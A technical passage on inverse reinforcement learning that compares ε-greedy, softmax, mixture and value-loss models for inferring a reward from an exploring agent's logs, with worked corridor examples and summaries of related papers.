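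Random sampling doesn't need a gradient, but it is slow. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the usual sampler, which solves the decision problem again for every set of weights it tries. Count-based scores stay constant within a region where the best actions are the same, so they give the sampler no direction there, and they jump at the region's border. If the best action changes in a state that the agent visited 100 times, the log-likelihood can change by 434 nats, and the sampler will practically never accept a step down of that size. Inside a region, the observer only has to check that the best actions are still best, which takes less computation than solving the problem from scratch.

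These difficulties disappear when the observer has a short list of goals, since it is then enough to solve for each one and count.

### Near-ties and a tolerance

The ε-greedy likelihood treats an action whose value is 0.001 below the best as a full deviation and penalizes it as much as walking through the door. If a network's learned values rank that action first, the log-likelihood of the true reward falls by 4.34 nats on every visit, compared with 0.04 under the softmax with β = 43.4.

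Rounding errors in the observer's own calculations can cause the same problem. Suppose two actions tie exactly and the agent takes each on 50 of 100 visits. If rounding makes one look better by a billionth, the observer will count 50 deviations that never happened. With four actions and ε = 0.05, this lowers the log-likelihood of the true reward by 149 nats.

One fix is to treat every action whose gap is at most some tolerance δ as tied for best. A very small δ is enough for rounding, but a δ that also allows for errors in the network's values should reflect the size of those errors. For example, if each learned value is within 0.01 of the true one, the network can misrank two actions only when their true values differ by at most 0.02.

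A tolerance makes the predictions less precise. When two of four actions count as best, each has a probability of about 0.49, whereas a single best action would have about 0.96. In such a state, the tolerance improves the true reward's score only if the agent takes the second-best action on more than about 16% of visits.

Setting the tolerance δ too high can reverse the result. In the corridor history, the evidence for A comes from ordinary cells, where every wrong action has a gap of 0.1. If δ is below 0.1, A still leads by 39.1 nats. At δ = 0.1, all four actions in those cells count as best under both goals, so the 20 moves to the right no longer favour either goal. The only remaining evidence is the step through the door, which favours B by 4.34 nats.

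A tolerance also makes the score depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the counts when there is no tolerance, but with a fixed δ, shrinking a reward far enough brings every action within the tolerance. The observer therefore has to put all candidates on a common scale first, for example by giving them the same largest reward. The tolerance also moves the cutoff without removing it, so an action just outside the tolerance still counts as a full deviation.

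## Using a mixture of softmax and uniform noise

The *mixture likelihood* needs no cutoff between the best actions and the rest. It assumes that the agent draws its action uniformly with probability ε and otherwise follows a softmax over the Q-values:

P(a | s, R) = (1 − ε) exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)) + ε/n.

The softmax part covers mistakes that become rarer as the gap grows, such as a network picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal actions. The uniform part covers exploration. When ε = 0, the formula is the plain softmax. As β goes to infinity, it approaches the ε-greedy likelihood, with the greedy probability split evenly between tied actions.

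The mixture gives every action a probability of at least ε/n. A single step can therefore lower a candidate reward's log-likelihood by at most ln(n/ε), which is 4.38 nats with four actions and ε = 0.05. Under the plain softmax with β = 43.4, one step through the one-way door lowered the true goal's log-likelihood by 434 nats.

For the same 21-step corridor history, we set β = 43.4 and ε = 0.05. In the 10 cells where the two goals imply different moves, moving right has probability 0.927 under goal A and 0.024 under goal B, so each such move favours A by 3.64 nats. The final step through the door has probability 0.0125 under A and 0.9625 under B, which favours B by 4.34 nats. Overall, the mixture favours A by about 32 nats, whereas the softmax favoured B by 391 nats.

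The mixture gives A a smaller lead than the 39.1 nats from the ε-greedy likelihood, because a β of 43.4 already accounts for all of the agent's wrong moves in ordinary cells and the uniform part then counts them a second time. Fitting β and ε separately to each goal reduces A's lead to 19.7 nats, because a β of about 11 can then account for B's ten wrong moves. Under the softmax alone, fitting β separately to each goal left B ahead by 4.3 nats.

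The mixture also corrects the error that more data could not fix. Under the softmax, reward C, which has no prize and makes going up the best action at the door, fits the data better than the true reward by 3.1 nats per visit to the door cell. Under the mixture with the same β, the true reward fits better by about 2.1 nats per visit.

### An agent with both kinds of mistake

The mixture is most useful for an agent that explores uniformly and also misranks similar actions. The agent with churn in the five-cell corridor did both. It explored with ε = 0.05, and its learned values ranked up above right on 5% of its visits to cell 3. The table compares its expected counts over 10,000 visits with three fits, treating the visits as independent.

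| | Right | Up (gap 0.9) | Left (gap 1.71) | Door (gap 9) | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with churn | 9,150 | 600 | 125 | 125 | |
| Mixture, ε = 0.05, β ≈ 3.3 | 9,131 | 587 | 157 | 125 | −3,600 |
| ε-greedy, ε ≈ 0.11 | 9,150 | 283 | 283 | 283 | −3,842 |
| Softmax, β ≈ 1.9 | 8,199 | 1,483 | 318 | 0 | −5,555 |

The agent's true probabilities would score −3,596 nats, so the mixture comes within 4 nats of a perfect fit. Its only visible error is predicting slightly too many left moves, because a softmax that often confuses up with right must sometimes confuse left with right too.

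Near-ties need no special treatment. If two actions differ by a billionth because of rounding, the softmax part gives them practically the same probability.

The mixture still can't show how bad a very bad action is. With β = 43.4 and ε = 0.05, nearly all the probability of any action with a gap above about 0.2 comes from the uniform part, so actions with gaps of 0.3 and 10 have almost the same probability. The likelihood is also a product over steps, so a frozen network's repeated error still counts as new evidence on every visit.

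### Working out which steps were exploratory

The observer doesn't see whether a step was exploratory but can compute the probability that it was. By Bayes' rule, for the action a_t taken in state s_t,

w_t = (ε/n) / [(1 − ε) P_β(a_t | s_t, R) + ε/n],

where P_β is the softmax. The numerator is the probability of exploring and drawing this action, and the denominator is the total probability of the action.

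Which steps look exploratory depends on the candidate reward. Under goal A, the step through the door was almost certainly exploratory, and each move to the right has a 1.3% chance of having been a uniform draw that picked the best action. Under goal B, the step through the door was probably deliberate, and each of the ten wrong moves has a 51% chance of having been exploratory. The expected number of exploratory steps is 1.3 under A and 5.3 under B. With an ε of 0.05, we would expect 1.05 in 21 steps.

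With a short list of goals, the observer can evaluate the mixture for each one directly. To fit a reward with adjustable weights, the observer can use *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between the w_t and everything else:

1. Start with a guess for the reward, β and ε.
2. Compute w_t for every step.
3. Set ε to the average of the w_t.
4. Refit the reward and β with an ordinary softmax, giving step t the weight 1 − w_t.
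5. Return to step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

To see why this works, write the mixture as a sum of two terms, one for each explanation of the step. The logarithm of a sum is at least as large as a weighted average of logarithms, so for any w between 0 and 1,

ln[(1 − ε) P_β + ε/n] ≥ (1 − w) ln[(1 − ε) P_β / (1 − w)] + w ln[(ε/n) / w].

The two sides are equal when w = w_t. Steps 3 and 4 maximise the right-hand side, summed over the log, with the w_t held fixed. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives ε as the average of the w_t, and the terms that contain the reward and β form a weighted softmax log-likelihood. Since the right-hand side starts out equal to the true log-likelihood and never exceeds it, raising the right-hand side cannot lower the true log-likelihood.

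The weights also keep rare disasters from determining β. The fit still matches the predicted mean gap to the observed one, but it weights each step by 1 − w_t in both averages, so a step through the door contributes almost nothing.

Gradient ascent uses the same weights, because the gradient of a step's log-likelihood with respect to the reward is 1 − w_t times the gradient of its log-likelihood under the softmax alone. If the initial reward is badly wrong and β is large, most steps look exploratory, the gradient almost vanishes, and the search can stop at a reward under which the log looks like noise. Starting with a small β and raising it gradually makes this less likely, as does running the search from several starting points.

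### Telling β and ε apart

Either the softmax or the uniform noise can produce a wrong move, so several combinations of β and ε may fit a log equally well. At an ordinary corridor step, where every wrong action has a gap of 0.1, the three combinations in the table give each wrong action the same probability.

| ε | β | Each wrong action at a corridor step | Going through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
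| 0 | 43.4 | 0.0125 | about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ |
| 0.025 | 50.3 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |
| 0.05 | no finite value | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

Observing more corridor steps cannot distinguish these combinations. The observer needs states where the wrong actions have unequal gaps, such as the door step. There, the observer can estimate ε by multiplying the frequency of the worst action by n, then infer β from how much more often the agent makes milder mistakes. In the log of the agent with churn, the agent went through the door on 125 of 10,000 visits, which gives ε = 0.05. It moved up 475 more times than it went through the door, which gives a β of about 3.3.

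A pure ε-greedy agent has no such excess. In the earlier log of 80 visits to the door cell, each wrong action occurred once. The mixture reproduces these frequencies exactly only at ε = 0.05 and infinite β, where it becomes the ε-greedy likelihood. Expectation-maximisation approaches that limit slowly. Starting from β = 43.4, one round raises β to about 50, but after 100 rounds it is only about 79, and each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 23. The reported β therefore depends mostly on when the observer stopped. It's better to set an upper limit on β in advance and switch to the ε-greedy likelihood if the fit reaches it.

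In a real log, the counts of the wrong actions differ by chance. If the mild mistakes outnumber the passages through the door, the best-fitting β will be finite even though the agent's mistakes don't depend on the actions' values. Before interpreting a finite β, the observer should check that the excess of mild mistakes is larger than chance would produce.

### Using a known exploration schedule

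If the configuration file gives the exploration rate at each step, the observer can replace ε with that step's rate, ε_t. The formulas for the mixture and w_t otherwise stay the same, and the loop no longer updates ε. For a distributed agent, ε_t is the rate of the actor that took the step.

On the original DQN's schedule, the softmax part has no weight at the first frame, so that step gives no evidence about the reward. Halfway through the decline, at ε_t = 0.55, the 21-step history would favour A by 12.4 nats instead of 32. The observer doesn't have to decide where the exploratory phase ends, because early steps count for less. The schedule doesn't measure how good the network's values were at the time, though, so an observer who uses the early part of a log may want a separate, lower β for it.

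Knowing the exploration rate also removes the ambiguity at ordinary corridor steps. Suppose the agent takes each wrong action there on 2% of visits and its exploration rate is 0.05. Exploration accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so the softmax part has to produce the remaining 0.75, which requires a β of about 48.

An observer who can rerun the agent may not need w_t. The program can log the steps where it made a random draw, and the observer can leave those steps out.

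### A separate reliability for every action

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, start from Ramachandran and Amir's softmax but give each logged action its own inverse temperature, α, between 0 and 1, which they call the action's reliability. At α = 0 the action is a uniform draw and has no influence on the inferred reward.

The method is meant for *sparse* noise, where most actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. The prior on α therefore has to favour values near 1 without ruling out values near 0. Zheng and colleagues found no familiar distribution on this interval with the right shape, so they set α = exp(−γ²) and put a Laplace prior on γ, with density proportional to exp(−1.5 |γ|) in their experiments. This density peaks sharply at γ = 0, which corresponds to full reliability (α = 1), and has long tails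 that allow for outliers. The prior is fairly loose, with a 10% chance that α is below 0.1 and only a 39% chance that it is above 0.9.

Averaging over this prior makes the likelihood fall very slowly as a mistake gets worse. If three actions are nearly equal and the fourth has a gap of 10, the fourth has a probability of about 0.025. With a gap of 1,000, its probability would be about 0.005, so a mistake a hundred times as large lowers the log-likelihood by only 1.7 nats. For large gaps, the negative log-likelihood grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the gap, whereas with a Gaussian prior on γ it would grow with the logarithm itself.

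The fitting procedure alternates between the reward and the reliabilities, like the loop above. Estimating a reliability is harder than computing w_t, because the distribution of γ given the action has no closed form. Zheng and colleagues use a *variational* approximation, which replaces a difficult distribution with the closest member of a simpler family:

1. They rewrite the Laplace prior as a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with different variances, so that each step has two unknowns, γ and the precision (inverse variance) of its Gaussian.
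2. They approximate the joint distribution of the two by treating them as independent, and update each in turn.
3. The precision's distribution is an inverse Gaussian, whose mean is a simple formula.
4. The distribution of γ is symmetric and can have two peaks, so they fit a Gaussian to its positive half, draw samples from that and reweight them.

This took fewer than 80 samples on average and usually fewer than 10 rounds. The reward update bounds the softmax's awkward log-sum term, runs Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and takes the mean of the sampled rewards.

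Taking the posterior mean of the reward is risky because it averages over many rewards that conflict with the log. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with five states in a chain and a log that contains the optimal action in every state. The posterior mean still makes the wrong action optimal in one state, even with the prior centred on the true reward. The single most probable reward doesn't have this problem.

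Zheng and colleagues first tested their method on grid worlds with random costs. They generated each trajectory from a softmax, with a reliability of about 0.1 for a random tenth of the trajectories and about 0.9 for the others. They compared the Laplace prior with a Gaussian prior and with Ramachandran and Amir's original method, in which all actions are equally reliable. The Laplace version did best on all four measures: the error in the reward, the ranking of actions, the contrast between the reliabilities of good and bad trajectories, and the detection of bad trajectories.

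The second test was to infer the cost that taxi drivers in Shenzhen assign to each of about 500 road segments when they carry passengers. It used more than 3,000 trajectories, 15% of them for testing. A tenth of the training trajectories came from empty taxis or from drivers whom human labellers had marked as taking detours. The method's negative log-likelihoods on the test trajectories clustered around 0.04, or an average probability of about 0.96 per action, which was clearly better than the other two methods achieved. It was also the best at identifying empty taxis in data from four different days.

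These results support down-weighting outliers, but they don't test exploration. In the grid worlds, the bad trajectories followed the same softmax family that the method assumes. Zheng and colleagues also gave each trajectory a single reliability, instead of one per action, to make detection easier. A single reliability would fail for an ε-greedy agent, whose random draws affect isolated steps. If all 21 steps of the corridor history shared one reliability, its best-fitting value under goal A would be 0, and B would be favored by 4.3 nats before applying any prior on the reliability, as it was with a softmax fitted separately to each goal.

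We can view the mixture likelihood as a version of the per-action model in which the inverse temperature has only two possible values, β with probability 1 − ε and 0 with probability ε. These are the right two values for an ε-greedy agent, which at each step either follows its learned values or ignores them. With only two possibilities, the observer can compute w_t exactly, without samples or a variational approximation. A continuous reliability makes more sense for taxi drivers, who may be anything from slightly careless to dishonest.

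### Demonstrators of different quality

Other methods estimate reliability for a whole dataset or for each demonstrator. Choi and Kim put a prior on a single β and learn it together with the reward. They tested it on simulated experts who choose at random among all actions whose value is within some bound of the best. Their method lost less value than both a fixed β of 1 and maximum entropy inference at every bound they tried. But these experts never make a mistake larger than the bound, so the test doesn't cover mistakes like an exploratory step through the door.

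Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator an inverse temperature, which they call precision, and a bias, which they add to the true reward to get the reward that the demonstrator pursues. They write the bias as ε, but it is unrelated to exploration. Demonstrators with higher precision have more influence on the shared reward.

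In a grid world, they created 121 datasets, each containing 40 trajectories from each of five simulated demonstrators. Overall, the policies their method recovered did 30.3% better than those from maximum entropy inference, which treats all demonstrators alike. On a lunar landing task, they compared their method with IQ-Learn, which it extends. When the demonstrators were both noisy and biased, IQ-Learn reached 68% of the best demonstrator's score and their method reached 128%. When the demonstrators were biased but always took the action they valued most, IQ-Learn reached 94% and their method 130%. With clean demonstrations, the two were nearly equal, with IQ-Learn at 93% and their method at 98%.

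They also combined recordings of a trained agent with recordings of human players on two Atari games. Their method scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,248 for IQ-Learn. The human players outscored the agent, but their recordings differed from the simulator in colour and timing, and no method learned much from those recordings alone. Part of the gain may therefore come from discounting mismatched data rather than from recognising expertise.

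Most of these scores measure the recovered policy, which can be good even if the reward is wrong. The model doesn't uniquely determine the reward, because adding a term to the shared reward and subtracting it from every demonstrator's bias leaves all predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only one that maximises their likelihood and that they can't guarantee finding it.

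Fitting a separate precision β for each demonstrator also doesn't limit how much a single step can lower the likelihood. One exploratory move through the door would lower that demonstrator's β, and so reduce the weight of all its sensible moves. For a DQN with many actors, the observer should instead fit one reward and one β to all of them, with a separate ε for each actor. The only change to the loop is to average the w_t separately over each actor's steps.

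### Trembles and lapses

Experimental economists faced the same choice between noise models when they tested theories of how people choose between gambles. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, objected that earlier tests usually counted the answers that agreed with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. They fitted theories by maximum likelihood to 23 datasets with several thousand choices, assuming that people choose the wrong gamble with a constant probability, whatever the difference in value (Carbone and Hey, 1999, *Which Error Story is Best?*). Economists call this kind of error a *tremble*, and with two options it is the ε-greedy rule.

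Hey and Orme, also in 1994, assumed instead that people compare the two values with noise, so they make more mistakes when the values are close. This is a random utility model like the softmax, but with normally distributed noise.

Carbone and Hey fitted both error models to the same data, in which 80 people answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions, and combined each model with nine theories of preference. The constant-error likelihood jumps as a theory's parameters change, like the ε-greedy likelihood, so they had to fit it using simulated annealing.

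Neither error model was best for everyone. Ranking all 18 combinations of theory and error model for each person on the combined data significantly favoured the noisy comparison for 32 people and the constant error for 21. But the best single combination used the constant error and came first for 25 of the 80 people. The significance test for each person probably overstates the significance, since it treats the ranks of nine similar theories fitted to the same answers as independent.

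*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) found problems with all three models it tested. The constant error model generally fitted poorly. Hey and Orme's noise model predicted too many violations of *dominance*, where someone picks an option that is worse in every respect. In the third model, people draw their preferences afresh for each choice and then choose without error, so they never violate dominance, but a few people did. An occasional tremble would account for those few choices. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) then fitted various combinations to two samples of 46 people, each of whom answered 90 questions. Random preferences plus a tremble fitted best. This combination has the same structure as the mixture likelihood, because one source of variation depends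 on the values and the other does not.

Psychophysicists call the uniform part the *lapse rate*. An experimenter might show someone lights of varying brightness and fit a rising curve to the proportion they detect. Even when a light is easy to see, people occasionally blink or press the wrong key. *The Psychometric Function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) showed that forcing the curve to reach 100% can badly bias its estimated threshold and slope, because the whole curve has to shift to account for a few missed bright lights. The paper recommended fitting the lapse rate as well, within a narrow range. One step through the door lowers the fitted softmax β to 0.40 for the same reason.

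*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) also used this mixture, to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. It combined a softmax over the clips' total rewards with a 10% chance that the person answers at random, on the grounds that people's error rate doesn't fall to zero however different the clips are. Each answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, so one careless judgement adds at most 3.0 nats to the loss.

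Models of human choices don't always need a large uniform component. In *Cortical Substrates for Exploratory Decisions in Humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) had people choose repeatedly among four slot machines whose payoffs drifted over time. A softmax fitted their choices better than an ε-greedy rule. A mixture fitted to such players should therefore give a finite β and a small ε. For a frozen DQN with accurate values, it should recover the exploration rate and push β to its upper limit.

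## Assuming only a bound on how much value the agent loses

Each likelihood so far describes how the agent makes its mistakes. An observer who doesn't trust any such description can assume less, namely that the agent's policy as a whole, mistakes included, collects nearly as much reward as the best policy would. Write V\*(s) for the expected discounted reward from state s under the optimal policy, and V^π(s) for the same quantity under the agent's policy π. The assumption is

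V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ξ in every state s,

where ξ is the *value-loss bound*. Any pattern of mistakes is allowed, as long as they don't cost more than ξ in total.

Researchers usually write this bound as ε and call a policy that satisfies it "ε-optimal". This ε is an amount of reward, whereas the ε in "ε-greedy" is the exploration rate, a probability. Knowing the exploration rate gives almost no information about the bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, so that no policy can be worth more than 100. If every wrong action leads into a trap with no reward, an agent with four actions and an exploration rate of 0.05 can lose about 80 of those 100. If wrong actions only waste a step, the same agent loses very little.

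### From a log to weights on rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built a Bayesian method on this assumption. They had already floated the idea in a footnote to their earlier paper, which used a softmax. Now they called the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify" and argued that it is more natural to state a belief about how close to optimal the agent is. Their method has four steps:

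1. Choose a prior over policies, update it on the log, and draw K policies from the posterior. The rewards play no part in this step. For example, if all action distributions in a state are equally likely beforehand, an action that the agent took N_a times in N visits has an expected probability of (N_a + 1)/(N + n), where n is the number of actions.
2. For every sampled policy and every candidate reward, compute the loss ℓ, the largest value of V\*(s) − V^π(s) over all states.
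3. Choose a prior over ξ. With an exponential prior, ξ exceeds x with probability exp(−cx), and its mean is 1/c.
4. For a given ξ, divide the weight among the rewards with a loss below ξ, in proportion to their prior probabilities, and give the others nothing. Then average over ξ and over the sampled policies.

With a finite list of rewards, the average over ξ is a finite sum, because the weights change only when ξ passes one of the losses. Take one policy and two equally plausible rewards with losses ℓ₁ < ℓ₂. If ξ lies between the two losses, the first reward gets all the weight, and if ξ is larger than both, they share it. Under the exponential prior, the odds in favour of the first reward are therefore

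2 exp(c(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)) − 1.

(If ξ is smaller than both losses, neither reward qualifies and step 4 divides zero by zero. Leaving those values of ξ out doesn't affect the odds.)

This looks a lot like a softmax, with c in place of β. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf still in effect choose a functional form, since the exponential comes from the prior over ξ. But the exponent now contains the loss of a whole policy instead of the gaps of individual steps, and the log affects the result only through the estimate of that policy. Once the observer knows the policy, more visits add nothing, so seeing a frozen network repeat one error a thousand times is no more misleading than seeing it ten times. The drawback is that the evidence for one reward over another also stops growing, however long the log.

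A constant reward fits best, because no policy loses any value under it. Scaling a reward down also improves its fit, because the losses shrink with it. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fix the scale by making the rewards of all states sum to 1, but a constant reward can still meet this condition, so the prior over rewards has to make it unlikely.

They also bound the error that comes from using only K sampled policies. For a finite list of rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated values is at most

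(2 + ½ √(ln K)) / ((1 − γ) √K).

With a discount factor of 0.95, the largest possible value is 20, and about 4,800 samples guarantee an error below 1. This guarantee covers sampling error and holds whether or not the prior over ξ suits the agent.

### The chain experiment

In Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's first experiment, the demonstrator explored ε-greedily with an exploration rate of 0.01. It acted in a chain of five states, with a reward of 0.2 at one end and 1 at the other, and a discount of 0.95. They compared the value-loss prior with a softmax whose β they inferred along with the reward. They scored each method by finding the best policy for the inferred reward and summing the value that policy loses over all states under the true reward.

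On logs of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the value-loss version was consistently better than imitating the demonstrator, while the softmax version converged slowly. The value-loss version took longer per sample by a constant factor because it computes the sum in step 4.

The experiment doesn't show that the softmax fits ε-greedy agents worse, because the two versions were sampled differently. The softmax version drew rewards and values of β from the prior and weighted them by the likelihood of the log, so when the log is long, hardly any draws get a noticeable weight. The value-loss version drew policies straight from the posterior, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give as the reason for its efficiency. A better sampler for the softmax version might have closed much of the gap. The chain also contains nothing like the one-way door, so the experiment doesn't test the case where the softmax does worst.

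### Keeping every reward that satisfies the bound

The observer can fix ξ and keep every reward under which the agent loses at most ξ in value, instead of weighting rewards. This extends the feasible reward set from optimal agents to imperfect ones. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees one optimal agent and several worse ones, each with its own known bound.

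A policy loses value one action at a time. Each time it takes action a in state s, it gives up the action gap g(s, a). Its total loss from a given starting state is therefore the sum of these gaps, weighted by how often they occur, and the bound becomes

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) g(s, a) ≤ ξ,

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The condition must hold for every starting state. No term in the sum is negative, so each one must satisfy it alone:

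g(s, a) ≤ ξ / (d(s) π(a | s)).

If a second agent is known to lose little value and takes an action that the optimal agent never takes, that action's gap can't be large. Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal agent takes the first action, and the other agent, which loses at most ξ = 0.5, takes the second. The first reward must then exceed the second by between 0 and 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the reward pairs that the optimal agent's behavior alone would allow. If the second agent behaved exactly like the optimal one, observing it would rule out no further pairs.

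For a DQN, the observer could measure the loss from exploration by running the same frozen network with exploration rates of 0 and 0.05. In the long corridor with the minor mistakes and the one-way door, the exploring agent loses 20 × 0.00375 + 0.1275, or about 0.20, per walk. Even an observer who knew this figure exactly could conclude only that the door's gap is at most 0.2025/0.0125 = 16.2, because an upper bound on the loss limits how serious a mistake can be but can't show that it is serious. The same limit applies to every wrong action in the ordinary cells, where the true gap is 0.1.

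Poiani and colleagues also cover agents known to lose *at least* a certain amount. Someone who had the agent's recorded scores with and without exploration could use both kinds of bound, but these would determine only the total loss, not which mistake causes it.

In most cases the observer has no such scores and must get ξ another way. Poiani and colleagues derive it for an agent that is optimal for a different discount γ′, which loses at most 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). With discounts of 0.99 and 0.98, this bound is 100, the largest value any policy can have, so every policy satisfies it.

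The extra agents also take more data. An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), assumes an observer who doesn't know the environment's dynamics. The observer picks a state and an action, and sees the resulting next state and one action from each agent. Suppose there are m states and n actions, and the observer wants the feasible set to within a distance h, with a failure probability of at most f. Poiani and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the number of queries in the hardest problems, up to constant factors:

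- m n (m + ln(1/f)) / (h² (1 − γ)²), which applies even when the observer sees only the optimal agent;
- q² m ln(1/f) / (h² p), which the sub-optimal agents add.

Here p is the smallest nonzero probability with which a sub-optimal agent takes any action, and q is the largest ξ divided by p. The second bound assumes q is below 1. When q is at most 1, querying every state and action equally often matches the larger of the two bounds, up to logarithmic factors.

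For an ε-greedy agent, p is ε/n, which is 0.0125 for an exploration rate of 0.05 and four actions. The condition on q then holds only if the agent loses at most 0.0125 when rewards range from 0 to 1. Even the corridor agent fails this condition, because it loses about 0.02 per walk when we rescale the rewards so that the prize is 1.

### When no demonstrator is optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume an optimal agent. Each demonstrator comes with a declared bound on its loss, and the observer keeps the rewards that satisfy all the bounds at once. The paper measures loss from the usual distribution of starting states instead of the worst state, so poor choices in states that a demonstrator rarely reaches add little to the loss. The constraints are linear in the reward and some auxiliary state values, so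 standard linear programming can search the rewards that satisfy them.

Adding a demonstrator shrinks the set of rewards if, under at least one reward still in the set, the demonstrator's loss would exceed its declared bound. Otherwise, the set stays the same.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how badly the truly optimal policy can do under a reward that remains consistent with the bounds. The first is useful if the demonstrators' bounds are small and some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions about as often as the optimal policy does. The second requires that, under every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would lose more than its bound permits. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal, but the declared bounds must be nearly tight, and different demonstrators must go wrong in different places. The observer can't check this requirement without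 already knowing the optimal policy, but it explains how several bad demonstrators can jointly reveal a goal that none of them pursues well.

An experiment tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with a fall from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy.

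In a second test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was fine-tuned to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score.

These are large differences, but the demonstrators' errors were systematic. A demonstrator that doesn't know about a portal ignores it every time, much as a frozen network repeats an error, and no demonstrator in the grid took a uniformly random action. Maximum entropy also used an inverse temperature of 1 for every demonstrator in the grid, and fitting it might have helped. The result also depends on how Kim and colleagues pick one reward from the set. They choose the reward that most separates the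 demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, which excludes the constant reward.

The main practical difficulty is that someone has to specify the bounds. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. Tightening them too far rules out the true reward, and with an ε-greedy agent this can happen sooner than expected.

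### The bound still reacts to rare disasters

The corridor agent explores at the same rate everywhere, but it loses an average of 0.00375 in value at an ordinary step and 0.1275 at the door step, 34 times as much. An observer who set the bound ξ from 21 ordinary steps would choose about 0.08. If one of those steps were the door step instead, the agent would lose about 0.20, and the observer would reject the true goal even though the agent is no less greedy.

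The table gives the loss per walk for an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly. As before, goal A is the true one, goal B has the prize behind the door, and reward C has no prize and slightly favours going up at the door. The last column is for a policy that always takes the agent's most frequent action, going right.

| Candidate reward | Loss of the agent's policy | Loss of its most frequent actions |
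|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 |
| A, with a gap of 1,000 at the door | 12.6 | 0 |
| B | 10.9 | 11 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The disaster counts less against the true goal here than under the softmax, where every passage through the door added to the evidence against that goal. Here the door adds its probability times its gap, or 0.125, to the loss, however many passages the log contains. With an exponential prior of mean 1, the odds favour A over B by about 88,000 to 1.

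But the agent loses less under C than under the true reward, A. Any ξ that admits A therefore also admits C, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's weights favour C however long the log is. Putting all rewards on a common scale doesn't reliably fix this. If C also included a prize of 10 that the agent receives whatever it does, C's largest reward would match A's, but the losses would stay the same.

The problem is worse when the door's gap is larger. If the gap were 1,000, the agent would lose 12.6 per walk under the true goal, and any bound loose enough to allow that goal would also allow B.

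### Scoring the most frequent action

An ε-greedy agent takes its greedy action most often, so the observer can find the most frequent action in each state, build a policy that always takes it, and apply the value-loss bound to that policy instead. The measured loss then no longer includes the loss from exploration. Under A, it falls to zero however bad the door is, as the last column of the table shows.

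The bound now limits the value the agent loses because its learned values rank actions wrongly, so ξ should usually be much smaller than before. The odds favour A over C by only 1.1 to 1 with a prior mean of 1, but by about 300 to 1 with a mean of 0.01.

This method gives a slightly worse action only a small penalty, whereas count-based scoring treats it as a full mistake. If the network picks an action that is worse by 0.001, the loss under the true reward rises by only 0.001 for each expected visit to that state.

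The observer needs enough visits to identify the greedy action. For a particular wrong action to be at least as frequent after N visits, the difference between the two counts has to end up at or below zero, when its expected value is N(1 − ε). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent variables can stray from its mean, then gives

P(the greedy action is not the most frequent) ≤ (n − 1) exp(−N (1 − ε)² / 2).

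With four actions and ε = 0.05, 13 visits bring the bound on the error rate below 1%. To be 99% sure of getting all of 1,000 states right, the observer needs 28 visits to each. The bound is loose, since three visits are enough to bring the actual error rate in a single state below 0.5%. But exploration early in training makes the task much harder. At ε = 0.9, the bound requires more than 1,100 visits to a state.

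One walk through the corridor is not enough for this method to identify the goal. In the 21-step history where the agent went through the door, its most frequent action in the door cell is going down. Scored on that action, the agent loses 10 under A and 1 under B, so the method favours the wrong goal. The ε-greedy likelihood avoids this error because it includes the moves in the other cells, which are evidence about whether the last step was exploratory. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's method can't use that evidence if the prior treats states separately, because it estimates the policy before it takes any reward into account.

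The greedy action also has to stay the same while the observer counts actions. This holds for a frozen network. In a training log, the agent's ranking of actions may change many times between visits to a state, so taking the most frequent action in each state may combine choices from different stages of training into a policy the agent never followed.

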